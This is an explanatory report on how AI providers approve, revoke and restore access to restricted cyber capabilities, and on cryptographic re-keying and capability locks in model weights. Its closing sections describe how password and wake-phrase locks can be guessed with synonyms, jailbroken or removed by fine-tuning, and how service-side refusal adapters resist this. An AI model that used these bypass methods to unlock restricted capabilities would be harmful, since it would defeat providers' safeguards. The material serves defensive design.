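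*Project Glasswing* preceded these tiers. Anthropic used it to give selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a gated research preview. Besides the launch partners, Anthropic admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It later invited another 150 from more than 15 countries, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, and each had to meet its security requirements first. Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on them would do. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it estimates that a major attack on most of the added partners could affect more than 100 million people.

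| | Daybreak | Cyber Verification Program | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Individuals for Blue, organisations for both tiers | Individuals for Defense Access, organisations for all tiers | Organisations that Anthropic selects |
| Length of approval | No published term | No published term | Existing access continues on existing terms |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A failed security requirement, or OpenAI's sole discretion | Activity that violates policy, at Anthropic's sole discretion | For newer models, the rules of the Cyber Verification Program |
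| Way back | Reapply; Support cannot override a verification decision | A refused applicant can reapply after seven days | No new approval needed for current models |

An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the company moved Glasswing members to Specialized Access without reviewing them again for current models. Anthropic avoided interrupting their work this way, but passed up a convenient chance to check whether each member still needed the access.

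Misuse can lead to withdrawal of access only if someone detects it. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for cyber abuse. Some organisations are exempt and can use the programme without data retention. Anthropic has the same right to revoke their access, but it probably has less evidence to justify doing so.

#### Short credentials under an open-ended approval

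Anthropic limits credentials much more tightly than approvals. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access permits only API keys that expire within seven days. After that, it will permit no API keys. In Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, the two higher tiers already require API keys to be turned off. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the system it runs on and receives a temporary token.

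So a stolen Defense Access key works for at most a week, while the customer's approval can continue indefinitely. The arrangement that would suit the security firm best combines an hourly token with a yearly review. Defense Access has the hourly token, or something close to it, but not the yearly review.

Review capacity may be part of the reason. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications in two weeks but says high demand is currently delaying decisions. If 1,000 organisations each needed a yearly renewal, reviewers would have about 20 more cases every week, and new applicants would wait longer. A provider could reduce the load by automating checks where possible. Anthropic already asks some applicants for a current security certificate. A provider could use software to request a new certificate when the old one expires, and involve a reviewer only if none arrives.

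#### Outsiders who come in through an approved company

In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor. A gateway that checks only an approved company's credential will admit anyone who uses it. If the vendor gives each person and system a separate credential, the vendor or the provider can cancel the one that leaked. If everyone shares one credential, the provider must either cut off the whole vendor or leave the outsiders connected.

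OpenAI's terms deal with this mainly by making the customer responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials. The customer may not share them with third parties and must report suspected misuse immediately. That gives customers a reason to be careful, but access can't be cut off until somebody notices the misuse. An IP allowlist would help before then, unless the outsiders are working from inside the vendor's network.

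#### Access for biology and for evaluators

Much less is public about access to restricted biology capabilities. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a third-party guide from mythos.one, mentions a path that Anthropic runs with the US government to give life-science researchers access to Mythos, and says access was limited to US organisations as of September 2026. The admission criteria, the length of an approval, the grounds for withdrawal and the route of appeal remain unclear. Anthropic's approval for cyber work leaves its biology safeguards in place at every tier.

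A fixed term is easy to justify for evaluators, because an evaluation has a natural end. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a 30-day evaluator window. With a term that short, the start date matters. Anthropic's customers on outside cloud services wait about five business days after approval before they can use Mythos. If an evaluator faced the same delay and the 30 days began at approval, they would lose about a week. Starting the term at the first successful request would avoid this.

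### The August 2026 Daybreak fault

On 19 August 2026, people who had already passed OpenAI's checks found that Daybreak Blue was no longer available in their accounts. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user had completed verification only eight days earlier, and another had had access for a single day. The application page invited them to start verification as if they had never done it, and several said they had received no warning. One could no longer open old chats in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, because the account had lost access to the model those chats used.

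OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected a limited set of users, who would need to verify again. On its help page, it said it had corrected an issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It also apologised for the error.

Those explanations leave two possibilities. The fault may have erased valid results, which would make every removal a *wrongful revocation*, meaning the withdrawal of access from somebody who still qualifies for it. Or some people may have passed the original checks when they should have failed, in which case OpenAI was right to remove them and wrong only in not warning them. OpenAI doesn't disclose the reasons for individual results, so the users couldn't tell which had happened to them.

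Verifying again did not always work. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, the original poster reports that Support confirmed the fault and told them to reapply, but then could not restore the earlier approval or change the new finding that they were ineligible. In the other thread, a user describes three failed attempts, after which the page blocked a fourth. These are the users' own accounts, and people who verified again without trouble had little reason to post, so the threads can't show how often verifying again failed.

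On 20 August OpenAI told users that Daybreak verification "does not support retries or appeals". Users can now try again if the verification page offers another attempt, but OpenAI support still cannot override a verification decision.

The hardware-key rule caused a related problem. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held access since mid-April says their work email address was not eligible for Advanced Account Security. Support suggested a personal address. The user opened a new account, so OpenAI's systems treated them as a new applicant with no history. After completing Persona's steps, the user was told that the identity check had failed or the account was ineligible.

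#### What a recovery path needs

A provider needs to keep a copy of each approval so that it can restore access it revokes by mistake. In June 2026 another OpenAI fault wrongly suspended some users' accounts. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), an outage tracker's page with a machine-written summary, reports that the interruption lasted 2.8 hours and that OpenAI restored the accounts. These users didn't have to reapply, whereas the users affected in August did and so risked having their new applications fail.

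Restoring everyone at once would have been risky if the original checks were unsound. A middle course would be to give the affected users provisional access for perhaps two weeks while they verify again. Some people who should never have passed would have the capability during that time. That seems acceptable for Blue, which covers defensive work and keeps most of the usual safeguards, but it would be harder to defend for GPT-6 Cyber.

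The reason for a revocation should also determine how a user regains access. Reapplying makes sense for a user who let a requirement lapse, but much less for one who did nothing to cause the revocation. Recovery can be simple when the approval itself remains in place, as with Anthropic's limit on users. Suppose the security firm has 74 testers and one administrator on Red Team Access, and appoints a second administrator. Administrators count towards the limit of 75, so the firm is now one over. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, every assigned workspace then loses access. This is a severe penalty for a clerical slip, but access returns without a new application once the firm is back within the limit.

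Someone must also have the authority to correct errors in the record. A second user in the failed-verification thread asked OpenAI to check whether the "failed" result in its system matched Persona's result, rather than to approve them. By their account, Support kept answering that it could not override decisions. A support team can correct a recording error without reopening the decision itself, but it needs access to both records and permission to compare them. Anthropic has at least part of this access, since according to its *Identity verification*, it can consult a person's records through Persona's platform to review an appeal.

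Finally, the provider should test the recovery process before directing thousands of people to it, and should not count attempts that fail because of its own errors. A limit of three tries is reasonable against people who submit forged documents, but if the verification page is broken, the limit locks out honest users who keep trying.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two months before the August fault accidentally removed too many people, Anthropic deliberately cut off all users of two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It was responding to a government directive of 12 June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from using them, but the shutdown also affected users the directive did not cover. Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, and both models were available again from 1 July.

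To cut off only foreign nationals, a provider has to know its users' nationalities. A gateway can check only what the provider has recorded, typically an account, an organisation, a payment method and a list of permissions. If nationality is not recorded, the provider has to block everyone or knowingly leave some barred users connected, and a legal order all but rules out the second option.

Even a partial record of users' nationalities can greatly reduce the number of people wrongly cut off. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, 30% of them foreign nationals. If the provider has no record of nationality, it must cut off everyone to obey the order, including 70,000 people whom the order permits. Now suppose it knows the nationality of 80,000 users, 30% of whom are foreign. It blocks those 24,000 and the 20,000 whose nationality it doesn't know. The order permits about 14,000 of those 20,000,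 so the number wrongly cut off falls by about four-fifths. The provider can then ask the 20,000 for evidence of nationality and readmit permitted users as it arrives.

A network address shows roughly where a user is and a billing address shows where they pay from, but neither establishes citizenship. Even formal identity checks may not establish it. For the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic accepts either a passport or a driver's licence, and people can generally hold a driver's licence in a country where they are not citizens. Persona keeps the images of these documents, and Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems. To revoke access by nationality, Anthropic would need Persona or its own staff to extract each user's nationality and link it to their account.

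Nationality rules are harder still to enforce for organisations. Anthropic asks a business for its legal name, address and registration number. Those details are enough to enforce a rule about US organisations, but they don't show employees' nationalities. If 40 engineers send requests through one shared program, the gateway may be unable to distinguish between them. The company would have to identify the barred employees and remove their access itself, and the provider would have to trust that it had done so.

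Providers could respond by recording everyone's nationality in advance, but this sensitive record would be valuable to thieves and make discrimination easier. It might also be the wrong information to collect, since the next order could depend on residence, employer or line of work. For restricted capabilities, where users already show identity documents, a reasonable compromise would be for the verification company to keep the record and answer a yes-or-no question about a user's nationality when the law requires it. For an ordinary product with millions of users, it is probably better to accept that a narrow order will sometimes cause a broad shutdown, and to prepare to readmit people in groups.

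### Fast cut-off and the customers who depend on access

A provider that suspects abuse should cut off access before explaining why, so that an attacker has no time to prepare. But these suspicions are often wrong, because abusers are rare among people who have passed an identity check.

Suppose a programme has 10,000 approved users, ten of whom are abusing it. Its monitoring catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags one honest user in 200, or about 50 people. If the programme cuts off everyone it flags, about 85% of them will have done nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, but most flagged users will be honest whenever abuse is much rarer than false alarms.

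This shows that the speed of the review matters as much as the speed of the cut-off, not that the provider should wait. If a reviewer clears each of the 50 honest users within four hours, they lose at most 200 hours of access in total, compared with 16,800 if each review takes two weeks. A provider with quick reviewers can act on fairly weak evidence, but one whose Support team can't change a result should require much stronger evidence before revoking access, because its mistakes may be permanent.

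Customers who depend on access have reasons beyond an interrupted test to object to losing it. A security firm has probably trained its staff and written its software around one provider's model. Under OpenAI's terms, it may get no refund, and the "sole discretion" wording gives it few grounds to dispute the decision. A customer might reasonably fear that a company with such a broad right will withdraw access for commercial reasons while claiming to do so for safety.

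A provider can limit the disruption of a revocation by removing only part of a user's access. A Daybreak user who loses approval returns to the standard safeguards and can still have a model review code or suggest a patch. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow an approval as well as withdraw it. If a provider detects one suspicious attempt to build an exploit from a firm's account, it could block exploit development the same day and still allow malware analysis while it reviews the case.

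There is little reason to withdraw access quickly when nobody suspects abuse. In its retirement policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model and three months for a specialised variant, though it may move faster when safety or compliance requires it. OpenAI makes no comparable promise of notice before it withdraws a customer's own approval.

On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor, which resells the models' capabilities inside its product, therefore got 76 days' notice, compared with the six months OpenAI promises when it retires a generally available model. Cursor can probably connect a different model to its editor in that time, but its business customers may need longer to test that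 model and approve it for their code.

Cursor could negotiate the cutoff date with OpenAI, but the programmers who use its editor could not, because their agreement is with Cursor. A provider that cuts off an intermediary should base the notice period on how long the intermediary's customers need to switch. Hospitals or power companies that buy a restricted cyber capability through an intermediary could need much longer than 76 days. If the intermediary is suspected of abuse, the provider can't wait that long, and would do better to offer those customers their own temporary approvals.

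## Re-keying encrypted models so that revoked users miss later versions

A provider that delivers a model's weights as a file can't end a user's access by refusing later requests, but it can encrypt each new version and give the decryption key only to users approved at the time. A user whose approval has ended keeps the last version they could open but can't open later ones.

### One file and many small copies of its key

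Encrypting a large model separately for every customer would be wasteful. The provider can choose a random *content key* for each version and encrypt the weights once with it. It then encrypts the content key, which is only 16 or 32 bytes long, separately for each authorised user and puts the encrypted copies in a header at the front of the file. All users download the same file, and each authorised user opens it using their own entry in the header.

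*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a file format for language models that encrypts each tensor (a table of numbers holding part of the model's weights) under its own random key. The format then encrypts those keys under a master key, which a key server can release to users who satisfy a policy written into the file. The provider can choose which tensors to encrypt, so it could publish most of a model and restrict only a module that adds cyber skills. The format is designed to protect against someone who has the whole file but no keys, not against a customer who previously had the keys.

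Suppose a provider releases a new cyber model to eight firms on the first of every month. The security firm from earlier sections is firm 3. Its approval ends on 31 March, and nobody renews it.

1. When each firm joined, the provider gave it a long-term key of its own.
2. In late March, the provider finishes the April version, generates a random content key and encrypts the weights. The March content key is no help in working out the new one.
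3. At midnight on 31 March, the provider takes the current list of approved firms, which no longer includes firm 3.
4. The provider encrypts the April content key seven times, once under each remaining firm's long-term key. It puts the results in the header and posts the file on an ordinary download site.
5. Firm 5 downloads the file, decrypts its header entry to get the content key, and uses that to decrypt the weights.
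6. Firm 3 can download the same file but finds no entry it can open. Its March model still runs as before.
7. If firm 3 renews on 10 April, the provider sends it one more encrypted copy of the content key. The firm doesn't need to download the model again.

Each version of a model needs a new content key, because re-encrypting the old key for a shorter list of users does little to keep out revoked users. *Revocation-Ready CP-ABE Key Management for Blockchain-Based IoT Data Sharing* (Chiu, 2026) describes a system for sensor data that re-encrypts only a file's content key at the start of each period, or epoch, and leaves the large encrypted file unchanged. Older encrypted copies of the same content key stay on a shared ledger for auditing. A revoked user who saved last month's copy can still decrypt it with last month's private key and then read the file.

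These keys are random data unrelated to the model's contents. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) instead draws an unlocking key from the model's high-impact weights, but leaves key rotation and revocation to future work.

### Why removing one user takes so many messages

Many systems give all members of a group one shared key. Wong, Gouda and Lam, in *Secure Group Communications Using Key Graphs* (1998), explain why adding a member to such a group takes much less work than removing one. When someone joins, the server can encrypt a new group key under the old one for all existing members and send the newcomer a separate copy. When someone leaves, the server can't use the old key because the departing member knows it, so it has to encrypt the new key separately for each remaining member, which takes n − 1 encryptions in a group of n.

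Their remedy, now usually called the *logical key hierarchy*, gives members extra keys that they share with smaller groups. For the eight firms, the keys could form this tree:

```
                     1–8
               /             \
            1–4               5–8
           /    \            /    \
        1–2      3–4      5–6      7–8
        / \      / \      / \      / \
       1   2    3   4    5   6    7   8
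```

Each label stands for a key shared by the firms it names. Firm 3 holds its own key and the three above it, for 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. When it leaves, the provider replaces those three shared keys from the bottom up:

- It encrypts the new 3–4 key for firm 4.
- It encrypts the new 1–4 key twice, under the 1–2 key and the new 3–4 key.
- It encrypts the new 1–8 key twice, under the new 1–4 key and the 5–8 key.

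That makes five encryptions instead of seven, and the advantage grows with the size of the group. If every key in the tree has d branches below it, one departure from a group of n users takes about d × log_d(n) encryptions. For 1,024 users and two branches per key, that is about 20 instead of 1,023. Wong and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 8,192 clients and found that about four branches per key worked best.

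The drawback is that every member has to keep up with the key changes. If firm 4 leaves a laptop in a drawer for three months, the laptop needs the replacement keys it missed before it can open the newest model. The server also has to re-key after each departure. Li, Yang and colleagues (2001), in *Batch Rekeying for Secure Group Communications*, argue for handling departures in periodic batches instead.

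In Chiu's measurements, with 200 protected files and ten revocations a minute, re-keying after every revocation took 1,292 seconds of computation over a three-minute window. Batching the revocations reduced this to 775 seconds when re-keying every ten seconds and 129 seconds when re-keying once a minute. A provider that releases a model monthly batches revocations automatically, since it needs the list of approved firms only on release day. A firm revoked on either 3 April or 28 April would miss the May version.

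### Covering only the users who remain

*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) removed the need for users to update their long-term keys, which they receive only once. For each release, the provider finds a set of groups that together include every authorised user and no revoked user, then encrypts the new content key once for each group. This is a form of *broadcast encryption*, in which a sender transmits one message to everyone but only a chosen set of receivers can read it. The paper gives two ways to choose the groups.

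#### Complete subtrees

The *complete-subtree method* uses the tree above. If the provider revokes firm 3, it can reach everyone else with three keys, one each for firm 4, firms 1–2 and firms 5–8. If it also revokes firm 6, it needs four keys, one each for firm 4, firms 1–2, firm 5 and firms 7–8.

With N users, r of them revoked, the provider needs at most r × log₂(N/r) encrypted copies of the content key. A single revoked user's path to the top of the tree has log₂(N) branches leading off it, and each branch needs one copy. If several users are revoked, their paths merge towards the top, so each path adds fewer branches. Each user stores log₂(N) + 1 keys, one for each level of the tree.

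#### Subset differences

The *subset-difference method* also allows groups that exclude a smaller group within them, such as "1–4 except 3". With firms 3 and 6 revoked, the provider needs only two encrypted copies, one for "1–4 except 3" and one for "5–8 except 6". Revoking r users requires at most 2r − 1 copies, however many users there are in total. In Naor and colleagues' simulations, the average was about 1.25r copies.

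Each user belongs to about 4,000 such groups in a system of 1,024 users. To avoid storing a key for each group, the user stores a few *labels* and computes the keys when needed. A one-way function turns the label of any point in the tree into a group key and the labels of the two points below it. Nobody can run the function backwards to get the label above.

For groups of the form "everyone except X", firm 3 should be able to compute the key for "everyone except 5–6", but not for "everyone except 3" or "everyone except 1–4". The provider therefore gives it the labels for firm 4, 1–2 and 5–8, the three points that branch off its path. From the label for 5–8, the firm can work down to 5–6 and compute the key for "everyone except 5–6". It can't compute the key for any group that excludes it, because those keys come from labels on its own path.

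Firm 3 also needs two labels for groups within 1–4, one for groups within 3–4, and one key for when the provider has revoked nobody, bringing its total to seven. With 1,024 users, each needs 10 + 9 + … + 1, plus 1, or 56. For N users, the formula is ½(log₂ N)² + ½ log₂ N + 1.

#### An example with 1,024 users

Suppose the provider revokes four of 1,024 users. The complete-subtree method needs at most 4 × log₂(1,024/4) = 4 × 8 = 32 encrypted keys, and the subset-difference method needs at most 2 × 4 − 1 = 7.

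| Method | Encrypted keys to send | Keys each user stores | Must users process every update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per remaining user | 1,020 | 1 | No |
| Logical key hierarchy, one departure at a time | about 80 | 11 | Yes |
| Complete subtree | at most 32 | 11 | No |
| Subset difference | at most 7 | 56 | No |

For a large model, these savings hardly matter. At 16 bytes each, even 1,020 encrypted keys take up about 16 kilobytes, while the weights may take up hundreds of gigabytes. I think a provider with a thousand customers should use the simple list, since it is easier to build correctly and to audit.

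Trees are more useful when there are many users and little space. DVD Audio discs reserve 3 megabytes for the header. Naor and colleagues calculated that this was enough to revoke about 10,000 devices with the method then in use and about 250,000 with subset differences. A provider might face similar constraints if it sent small daily updates to millions of devices.

#### Returning users and saved files

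A lapsed user can keep downloading new versions in the hope of opening them later. If they register again and get a previously unused position in the tree, their new keys may open every version released while their access had lapsed, because the older headers also covered unused positions. Naor and colleagues suggest treating unused positions as revoked until the provider assigns them. Because these positions lie next to each other, this adds at most log₂(N) revocations to each header.

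A returning customer usually has little reason to want the older versions. The precaution matters more if the provider has withdrawn one of them because it was too dangerous.

### Monthly keys from a public update

With the methods above, whoever encrypts the model needs to know which users to exclude. *Identity-based encryption* can separate encrypting the model from tracking which users to exclude. It lets a sender use an ordinary identifier, such as an email address, as the recipient's public key, and a central authority issues the matching private key.

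An early way to add revocation was to encrypt for an identifier and a period, such as "firm 5, April". The authority then issued every unrevoked user a new private key each month, so its work grew in direct proportion to the number of users. Boldyreva, Goyal and Kumar, in *Identity-based Encryption with Efficient Revocation* (2008), reduced that growth from linear to logarithmic. Seo and Emura, in *Revocable Identity-Based Encryption Revisited*, describe how the scheme works:

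1. Each firm receives a long-term secret key once, over a secure channel.
2. On 1 April the authority publishes a single update, which anyone may read.
3. Firm 5 combines the update with its long-term key to make a decryption key that works for April.
4. Firm 3, whose access the authority has revoked, downloads the same update but can't make an April key from it.

The scheme uses the complete-subtree method to choose what goes into the update. A firm's long-term key has a component for each point on its path up the tree, and the update has a component for each group that the authority still wants to reach. In April those groups are firms 1–2, firm 4 and firms 5–8. Firm 5's key has a component for firms 5–8, so it can combine that component with the matching one in the update. Firm 3's key has no matching component. *Efficient Revocable Identity-Based Encryption via Subset Difference Methods*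 (Lee, Lee and Park, 2014) uses subset differences to make the update smaller.

This would be most useful if several companies supplied restricted modules to the same approved firms. Each supplier would need only a firm's identifier and the month, and one authority would maintain the list of revoked users. A single provider with a single model would gain much less, because it would still have to encrypt the content key once for each recipient.

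*Attribute-based encryption*, which Chiu uses, avoids that repetition. One encrypted copy of the key works for every user whose private key has the required attributes, such as "approved for cyber work" and "April". To revoke a user, the authority stops issuing them the current month's attribute. Encrypting a key under the most complex policy Chiu tested took about 0.19 seconds on a laptop, a negligible time for a monthly release.

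Public updates also introduced a weakness. A stolen monthly key should expose only that month's material, but Seo and Emura showed that in Boldyreva and colleagues' scheme, the monthly key contains part of the firm's long-term key. Someone who steals firm 5's April key can extract that part and combine it with later public updates to make keys for later months, as long as firm 5 remains approved. Seo and Emura's own scheme prevents this by adding fresh randomness to each monthly key. A provider that adopts public updates should choose a scheme with this protection, because otherwise one leaked key could expose a year of releases.

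### What a revoked user misses

Re-keying protects only the versions the provider releases after revoking a user's access, so its value depends on how much better those versions are than the one the user already has.

Suppose the March model can complete 40 of 100 tasks in a test of exploit writing, the April model can complete 42, and the model released a year later can complete 70. After one month, firm 3 can complete two fewer tasks than users with the latest model, and after a year it can complete 30 fewer. If the provider never improves the model, re-keying has no effect on firm 3 or anyone else who has already decrypted the weights.

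What these invented numbers mean depends on why the provider revoked access. If the firm stopped paying, the growing gap gives it a good reason to renew. If the firm is writing exploits for criminals, the main concern is the 40 tasks it can still do, and later releases don't take those away.

Re-keying works better for material that goes out of date quickly. A provider could put information about newly discovered software flaws in a separate module and release a new version every week under a new content key. A lapsed user would soon have an outdated module, although the main model would keep its general skills. If the danger comes from those general skills, the provider should not deliver the main model as an ordinary file to anyone whose access it may need to revoke.

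### How AACS revoked disc players

Blu-ray and HD DVD films are a large historical test of re-keying. They use the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), specified by its licensing body, AACS LA (2019). Each player leaves the factory with a set of secret device keys. Each disc has a Media Key Block, which serves the same purpose as the header in the model example. The player uses its device keys and the block to compute a media key, which unlocks the keys to the film.

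If someone extracts a player's device keys, AACS LA can issue a new block that doesn't work with them. The block uses the subset-difference method, and each revocation takes 1.28 encryptions on average. But only newly pressed discs contain the new block, so a revoked player can still play older discs.

The designers also seem to have limited how many keys a player must store. According to a reader's comment on Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), a blog post about tracing leaked keys, AACS divides its 31-level tree into 512 trees of 22 levels, so each player needs 253 device keys. A full 31-level tree would require 497 by Naor and colleagues' formula. This division makes the block larger, because each of the 512 trees needs at least one entry.

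In April 2007, after unprotected copies of films appeared online, AACS LA revoked the keys of a PC player made by InterVideo. According to Fox News (2015), users had to install a free patch to play new discs, while stand-alone players from Toshiba and Sony were unaffected. A commenter on Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* explained that existing discs would still play. A key that could decrypt every AACS disc released by then was already public, and revocation could not protect those discs. As the post's title indicates, attackers soon broke the updated system too.

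Re-keying is probably less effective for AI models than for films. A revoked user who still has last month's model can do most of what the new one allows, whereas an old film is a poor substitute for a new one.

AACS can also block a revoked PC program from playing older discs, once somebody has inserted a newer disc that lists the program as revoked. The drive keeps the newest revocation list it has seen on any disc and checks the program's identity against that list before the program can play a disc. This works only if the drive follows AACS LA's rules and the user can't bypass it. An ordinary computer running a decrypted model has no such component.

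### Shared keys and how to trace them

With Naor and colleagues' methods, revoked users can't open a new version even if they all pool their keys, but they can if just one authorised user helps them. Firm 5 can decrypt the April content key and text it to firm 3, which can download the encrypted model from the public site. Hardware that hides the decrypted model and its key from the user would make this much harder, but nothing technical prevents it with ordinary files.

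The usual reply is that the provider can identify the leaker and exclude them from the next release. Naor and colleagues describe a way to do this when somebody has used authorised users' long-term keys to build a pirate program. The provider gives the program specially prepared files and observes which ones it can decrypt, without needing to look inside the program.

Suppose the pirate program contains firm 5's keys. The provider prepares a header with one entry for firms 1–4 and another for firms 5–8, then tests the program with random data in place of the content key in one entry at a time. The program still works when the 1–4 entry is random but fails when the 5–8 entry is random, so the leaked keys came from firms 5–8. The provider splits that group into 5–6 and 7–8 and tests again, which narrows the search to 5–6, then tests firms 5 and 6 separately. With the complete-subtree method,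 finding one leaker takes three splits among eight firms and ten among 1,024.

The same approach works with several leakers, and the provider doesn't need to know in advance how many there are. The pirate program must decrypt reliably, and the provider must be able to reset it between tests, or it could detect the testing and shut down. Even if the provider can't identify a leaker, the procedure finds a combination of groups that disables the pirate program while still letting honest users decrypt.

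This method can't trace a leaked content key to the firm that leaked it, because all seven remaining firms have the same April content key. Decrypted weights can't be traced either if every firm receives identical files.

AACS gave players different keys for slightly different versions of the same video segments, so an illegal copy of a film contains a pattern of segments that points to the player that decrypted it. A 2007 presentation at an event of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, lists these "sequence keys" alongside video watermarking as the system's tracing layer.

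A model provider could do something similar with separately encrypted tensors. It could include two slightly different versions of each of ten tensors and give each customer the key to one version of each. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, enough to give each of 1,020 customers a different one. At 16 bytes per key, sending every customer ten keys would add only about 160 kilobytes to the file.

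It is unclear how well tracing would survive a deliberate attempt to defeat it. Two firms could compare their copies, find the tensors that differ and mix them, so that the leaked model pointed to neither firm or to an innocent third one. Further training might also blur the differences. Zhu and colleagues note that watermarks can help detect theft but can't prevent unauthorised use. Tracing probably deters companies with contracts and reputations to protect much more than it deters someone who has already decided to disappear with the model.

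A trace identifies the firm whose keys leaked, but someone else may have leaked them. If an intruder copied firm 5's keys, the test will point to firm 5 even though it did nothing wrong. The provider can revoke the stolen keys and issue new ones without ending the firm's approval, as it would with a stolen login.

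## Capability locks built into a model's weights

A weight lock hides only the restricted capability, whereas re-keying shuts a revoked user out of an entire new model. A provider can therefore give everyone the same working model and send approved users a key that unlocks the restricted capability. Depending on the design, the key is a phrase, a set of weight values or a secret arrangement of the weights.

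Researchers mostly test these locks against outsiders who have never had the key, but a user whose access has been revoked has already had the key and may also have a copy of the model. How well a lock supports revocation depends on what the provider has to change to cut off one user, and whether that user's old copy still works afterwards.

### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest unlocking key is a phrase that the user types along with the question. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such a lock to study how well testers can uncover hidden abilities. They trained it in four steps:

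1. They took a set of problems and collected two answers to each, one from a strong model and one from a weak model.
2. They put a password before and after each problem and paired it with the strong answer. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"
3. They paired the weak answer with the same problem without the right password. In 80% of these examples the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish." The rest contained none.
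4. They trained one model on both sets of examples.

The finished model answers like the strong model when it receives the password and like the weak model otherwise. But the strong model's ability is in the weights either way, and anyone who has the weights can train them further. El Feghali and colleagues report that a small number of demonstrations restored the locked ability. The demonstrations only have to teach the model to use the skill without the password, since the model already has the skill.

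SudoLM, a 2025 design, locks specific areas of knowledge instead of a general level of skill. Its makers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to withhold the protected knowledge unless the prompt contains a secret. El Feghali and colleagues consider it vulnerable to the same attack, because its secret is also ordinary text in the prompt.

*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk of a leaked API key when a company pays an outside service to fine-tune a model on its private data. Before uploading the data, the company adds a wake phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!" to the start of 90% of the questions and leaves their answers unchanged. It leaves the phrase off the other 10% and replaces their answers with "Sorry, I don't know." A thief with the API key but not the phrase should then get only refusals.

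The tests covered six open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. With the phrase, the models answered nearly every question in most tests. Without it, most answered very few, with some exceptions. Without the phrase, GPT-4o mini answered 1% of multiple-choice questions but 19% of those in a medical dialogue test.

The choice of wake word strongly affects how easily someone can unlock the model by guessing. When the wake word was "Vivid", the synonym "Bright" unlocked the model for 99.8% of questions, and even the unrelated word "Spark" worked for a third of them. The invented name "SylphicMind" resisted random words, but "EtherealMind" still unlocked the model almost every time. These tests cover only guessing, and a thief who had the weights could retrain the model instead.

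In all three designs, every user has the same secret, because the model learned it in training and nothing in the prompt shows who typed it. Suppose the provider revokes the security firm's approval, and 50 other firms use the same password. The provider has to train the model to respond to a new password and send it to the other 50. The old password stops working on a model the provider hosts once the new version replaces it, but if the firm has the weights, its copy will respond to the old password indefinitely. If each firm had its own password, the other 50 would not need new ones, but removing one would still take more training and would not affect copies already delivered.

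A provider that hosts the model can avoid sharing the password. Its service can add the password to approved users' prompts and remove it from everyone else's. Access then depends on the service's records, and the password only switches the model from one behaviour to the other.

### Locks that the service applies

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) proposes a lock that needs no password, for selling a chatbot's features, such as maths or coding, one at a time. For each feature, the provider trains an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse that kind of request. When a user logs in, the service checks which features they may use and attaches the adapters for all the others.

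Locket uses one adapter per feature, so four features need four adapters, each less than 2% of the model's size. Offering every combination of those features with separate models would require up to 15 specially trained models. At first, combining adapters made the model refuse almost everything, and its answers turned into strings of "Sorry, sorry". Locket therefore limits the combined strength of the adapters in each layer of the model. In one typical case, the best limit was 80% of the strength of the strongest single adapter.

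They also trained the adapters to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. For each training question, they searched for the small change to the model's internal activity that would most help it answer, then trained the adapter to refuse despite that change.

In tests on a maths model with 7 billion parameters, locking maths reduced its accuracy on maths problems from 40% to zero. Its score on writing database queries rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.95, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 53% to 51%. Across three models, the jailbreaks succeeded at most 5% of the time. Against a password lock that He and colleagues trained for comparison, they succeeded between 12% and 97% of the time. The password lock also worked poorly on two features at once. When the researchers locked maths and database queries together, the model still solved 35% of the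 maths problems.

The provider revokes one user's access to a feature by changing that user's entry in its records and attaching one more adapter, which takes about a second and doesn't disrupt other users. But the service chooses the adapters once per session, so a user who is already logged in keeps the old permissions until the session ends. A provider that wants to revoke access sooner also has to close open sessions.

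Locket's adapters add refusals to a base model that still has every locked capability, so if a fault stops an adapter from loading, the user gets the capability it blocks. A stolen copy of the base model has no lock for the same reason. He et al. assume that users can only send prompts and read answers, and they acknowledge that earlier work restored locked features by fine-tuning the weights.

#### Role keys

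*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) combines a trained password with a scrambler in the provider's software. Each of three roles (general, code and maths) has its own key. The training examples contain a normal answer if they begin with the role's key, and only a block marker if they have no key. When the model runs, the software scrambles the numbers the model has computed just before it turns them into words, and unscrambles them only if the request has the right key. In practice, the service doesn't run the model for unauthorised requests and returns the block marker immediately.

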